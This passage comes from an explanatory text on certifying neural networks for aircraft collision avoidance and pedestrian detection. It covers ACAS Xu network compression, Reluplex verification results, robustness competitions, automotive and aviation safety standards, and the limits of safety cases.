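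ACAS X, its successor, uses a table instead of rules. The designers assign each outcome a penalty, and a program works backwards from the moment of collision to find the best advisory in every situation. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If carrying on has a 3 percent chance of ending in a collision, its expected penalty is 30. If a turn lowers the chance to 0.5 percent, its expected penalty is 5 plus 10 for the advisory, or 15, so the system should advise the turn. If carrying on had only a 1 percent chance of a collision, its expected penalty would be 10, while a turn that lowered the chance to 0.2 percent would have an expected penalty of 12, so the system should give no advisory.

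The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its table for turns, which has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
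- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

For each combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The table covers 120 million combinations, so it has 600 million scores. Even after the designers made it 180 times smaller, it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for the certified computers in existing aircraft. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something below 120 megabytes.

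### Forty-five small networks

A neural network can replace the table if it takes the same inputs and produces nearly the same scores. Julian and colleagues trained one with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which need only 2.4 megabytes. Unlike most developers of learned models, they could check the network at all 120 million points in the table instead of relying on a sample, because every entry was a labelled example. The network's advisory differed from the table's at 2 percent of those points.

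The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can make the network select the wrong one. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the loss to penalise errors more heavily if they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The network reproduced each kind of turning advisory in 90 to 94 percent of cases with the new loss, compared with 72 to 74 percent with an ordinary one.

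The network was also 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one network runs at a time, and each needs just the other five inputs. Plots of the networks' advisories looked much like plots of the table's, but in simulated flights the first set of networks led to 25 percent more near mid-air collisions than the table. After two changes to the training data, a new set did about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

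| | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67% | 65% |
| Encounters in which the advised direction reversed | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Storage | over 2 GB | about 2.4 MB |

Even ten million simulated encounters test only some of the values the five inputs can take, because those inputs can vary continuously. Wrong outputs in a region between the tested values could steer one aircraft into another.

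### How a proof splits into cases

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to check every possible input at once. They used an early set of the 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. Every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could quickly decide whether any input leads to a forbidden output.

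A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the difficulty. Let x be the input and y the output:

a = max(0, x),  b = max(0, −x),  y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output can be as large as 1, so looking at the neurons separately shows only that y is at most 2. To get a tighter bound, we have to consider whether each ReLU is on (it passes its sum through) or off (it gives 0).

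| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is linear within each row, and y never exceeds 1, so the proof is complete. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.9, the first row would have contained a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

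Two neurons give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them. If x lies between 0.2 and 1, for instance, the first neuron must be on and the second off, so neither needs to be split into cases. When the ranges don't determine whether a neuron is on or off, Reluplex first guesses values for the neurons and repairs any that break the ReLU rule. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs have failed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons. No known method is fast for every network, though, because the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found a method that is always fast for any problem in that class.

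### What Reluplex proved

The ten properties checked are short statements about the networks' inputs and scores. The lowest score marks the best advisory. The times exclude attempts that ended without an answer.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
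| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held in 1, violated in 35 | 23 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 8 |
| Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 3 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 |
| Intruder far away, no previous alert: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
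| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 6 |

The checks took about ten days altogether. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler problems in at most 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three and ran out of time after four hours on the rest.

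The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the "weak left" case, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 other violations were harmless. They occurred because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable and that the requirement was wrong.

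Some of the proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. The third property applies to an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with each aircraft flying toward the other at more than 950 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. The proof rules out a gross mistake, but it doesn't show that the system warns in time. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make a proof invalid. A network that passed every check would still advise a turn in the wrong direction if the transponder data put the intruder on the wrong side.

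### Why nobody can write the formula for a pedestrian

"Never advise a turn towards a nearby intruder" is easy to make precise. The fifth property in the table covers one version of it. With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, it reads:

if 250 ≤ distance ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ direction ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ heading ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ own speed ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ intruder's speed ≤ 400,

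then "strong right" has the lowest score.

Five ranges describe the situation completely, and every number in them has a physical meaning. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is harder to write as a formula. The second half is simple, since the detector has to return a box around the person. The first half would have to state, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. People can be tall or short, in a wheelchair, behind a pushchair or in costume. Nobody has a formula that covers them all, and if one existed, it could serve as the detector in place of the network.

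Researchers instead prove something weaker, that no small change to the pixels of a photograph whose correct answer is known will alter the network's answer. This is useful against the deliberately altered images described earlier, but it covers only images very close to photographs somebody has already labelled, so it doesn't show whether the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new photograph. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a detector that never detected anybody would pass every test of whether its answers stay the same.

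Even this weaker proof is hard for realistic networks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools for the task. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools. The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex had taken an average of about an hour and a half for each check it finished.

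The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO for images of 52 by 52 pixels, which can be smaller than a pedestrian in the background of an ordinary photograph. Another test checks whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond.

Ladner and colleagues also give figures for image classifiers trained in a way that makes proofs about them easier. In the table below, proven accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a tool has proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change alters the label. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255.

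| Images | Permitted change in each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a developer who wants proofs has to give up much accuracy. That would be a bad trade-off for a car, because a pedestrian in an unusual position is a much more common danger than a pixel pattern chosen by an attacker.

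The tools can also be wrong. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch false proofs, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

### Tracing every line of code

Software safety standards rely on requirements that people can write down. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft, and ISO 26262 covers cars. Both follow the V-model, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Developers start with a requirement for the whole system, such as "warn the pilot if another aircraft is close and getting closer", and break it into smaller requirements until each is simple enough to program. They link every piece of code to the requirement it implements and every requirement to its tests, so an assessor can check why any line of code is there.

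For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The pilot's warning depends on two conditions, so it needs at least three tests.

| Close? | Getting closer? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the first condition matters, and comparing the first and third shows that the second does.

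ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Brake failure at speed, for example, gets a far higher rating than radio failure. A higher rating brings stricter requirements for design and testing.

A neural network can pass the formal parts of these tests without providing much evidence that it behaves correctly. The program that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplication and addition, so a handful of inputs may exercise every line of code and switch every ReLU both on and off. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight implements a particular requirement. Retraining the network to fix one mistake may change thousands of weights and alter behaviour that was previously correct.

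Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, trace the problem to how a learned model gets its rules from examples, so a specification would have to cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, reached a similar view in a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and Thales. They list seven main challenges, including writing the specification, checking that the data are representative, and verifying the result.

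### Failures without a fault

When the Honda hit a dummy in reflective clothing in the IIHS tests of automatic braking, its camera, computer and brakes may all have worked as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. According to the National Academies, it addresses systems that work as intended but encounter situations they can't handle, and also misuse the maker could have foreseen.

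Developers using ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They change the system or restrict its operating domain to handle those they find, then search for more through simulation and road tests. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk from unknown situations is low enough, and a developer can't list situations that nobody has thought of. Tambon and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the standard for lacking strict criteria on unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks.

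ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to the learned model. A carmaker has to derive requirements for the model from what the vehicle must do, then derive requirements for the data from the model's requirements. If the car will drive at night, the carmaker has to show that the training and test data include enough pedestrians in the dark. The document also covers labelling, testing and monitoring after release. It doesn't set a miss rate that every pedestrian detector must meet, because the acceptable rate depends on the rest of the car.

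UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, the kind of argument from evidence that Waymo makes for its software updates, and to have independent assessors examine it. A very small part of one might run as follows:

1. The car fails to notice a pedestrian in its path no more than once in a million encounters.
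2. This holds because the camera misses no more than 1 in 10,000, and the lidar finds 99 percent of those the camera misses.
3. The evidence for both figures comes from tests in each kind of light and weather in which the car may drive.

A real safety case has hundreds of such claims, including some about maintenance, the staff who help the cars remotely, and what happens after a crash. UL 4600 lists many topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it doesn't set a minimum for how safely the car must drive.

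### What aviation regulators will accept

International standards bodies have accepted ACAS X with its lookup table, but not with neural networks in the table's place. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe compressing the table into networks as research. A computer optimises the table before the aircraft flies, much as it would train a network. In use, though, the table is a long list of fixed numbers that engineers can inspect entry by entry. Its designers have tested it in flight and in simulated encounters modelled on radar records.

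In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found no method for certifying software based on machine learning. That year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on such software, covering systems that assist a person. A second edition in 2024 added systems that share tasks with a person, but not systems that act without human oversight. This edition covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA published a first set of formal specifications for comment.

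The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less far along. Its 2024 roadmap also separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. But it is a plan of work and sets no criteria for manufacturers to meet. An earlier FAA proposal would have replaced the detailed steps of DO-178C with three broad properties. Developers would have to define the intended behaviour correctly, build a system that behaves that way, and make sure that anything extra in the system does no harm. Tambon and colleagues note that this is hard to enforce without a checklist. It would also be hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, because developers would struggle to define the intended behaviour correctly.

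At the end of 2025, a manufacturer could therefore ask for case-by-case approval of a fixed model with a limited job, especially if a pilot or conventional software could catch its mistakes. Neither agency offered a general route to approval for a network whose error alone could destroy an aircraft. The usual target for such failures is one per billion flight hours. A manufacturer also could not expect approval for a model that kept learning in flight.

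Conventional software is a realistic backup for the ACAS Xu networks because a complete table of correct answers exists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies safeguards for neural networks on two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. One simple safeguard would be a list of the points where the network disagrees with the table. The software would check this list first and use the network only for points not on it. If the network disagreed at 2 percent of 120 million points, the list would have 2.4 million entries. Storing each point's position and five scores would take roughly 14 bytes, so the list would need about 34 megabytes, well within the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues aimed for. A carmaker can't do the same for pedestrian detection, because it has no complete table of correct answers.

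### A convincing argument can be wrong

The objection to safety cases is that they are written to show that a system is safe, and people who look for support for a conclusion tend to find it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the case had missed key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for thirty years was safe anyway.

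An error can also be in a single number. In the example above, the lidar's 99 percent figure has to hold for the pedestrians the camera misses. If the developers measured it on all pedestrians, they have treated the two sensors' misses as independent, and the car may overlook far more than one pedestrian in a million. An assessor who checked only the logic and arithmetic would find no mistake and approve the case.

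Defenders reply that a written argument at least shows the assessor what to check. The second claim is about the pedestrians that the camera misses, so a competent assessor would ask whether the tests included them. If the developer had reported only a million test miles, nobody would have known to ask. A company can also follow every rule in a standard and still test the wrong thing. UL 4600 also requires developers to keep measuring whether their claims hold once the cars are on the road, and to correct the safety case if a claim fails.

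I find the reply convincing for claims that a fleet can check before anyone gets hurt. A car passes many pedestrians who are in no danger, and each gives the developers another chance to compare the camera with the lidar. People whom both sensors miss are harder to find, because neither sensor registers them at the time. If the car detects such a person later, from closer up, engineers can use the recording to work out how long both sensors missed them. If it never does, the person won't appear in the company's figures unless there is a crash or somebody reports a near miss.
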